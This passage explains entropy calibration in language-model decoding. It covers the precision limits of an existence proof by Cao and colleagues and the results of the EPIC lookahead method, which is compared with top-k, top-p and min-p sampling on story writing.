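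The proof assumes that some efficient learning method can predict future entropy on new text to within any chosen $\delta$. Cao and colleagues consider this plausible because neural networks can learn to predict many things accurately. But the guarantee requires very precise predictions. Near the start of a 1,000-token text with 2.5 nats per token, the future entropy is about 2,500 nats. Keeping the calibration error below 0.1 nats per token would require predicting that total to within 0.05 nats, or 0.002%. The procedure also needs a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, so Cao and colleagues present it as evidence that a solution exists, not as a usable method.

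Soon afterwards, Ahmed and Singh (2026) introduced a practical approximation called EPIC in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*. EPIC estimates entropy only a few tokens ahead and uses a single fitted $\alpha$. It avoids checking the whole vocabulary by ruling out tokens that couldn't be selected even with the most favourable future entropy. With a lookahead of four tokens, the entropy of the generated text closely followed the target, while top-k, top-p and min-p sampling (which drops tokens far less likely than the top one) consistently missed it.

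On story writing, a GPT-5 judge preferred EPIC's text to min-p sampling's 58% of the time and to top-k sampling's 54% of the time. EPIC's stories also overlapped less with one another than those from the truncation methods. This suggests that looking ahead can improve both quality and diversity, although the lead over top-k is small. Ahmed and Singh did not compare model sizes, so their results don't show whether larger models need less correction.
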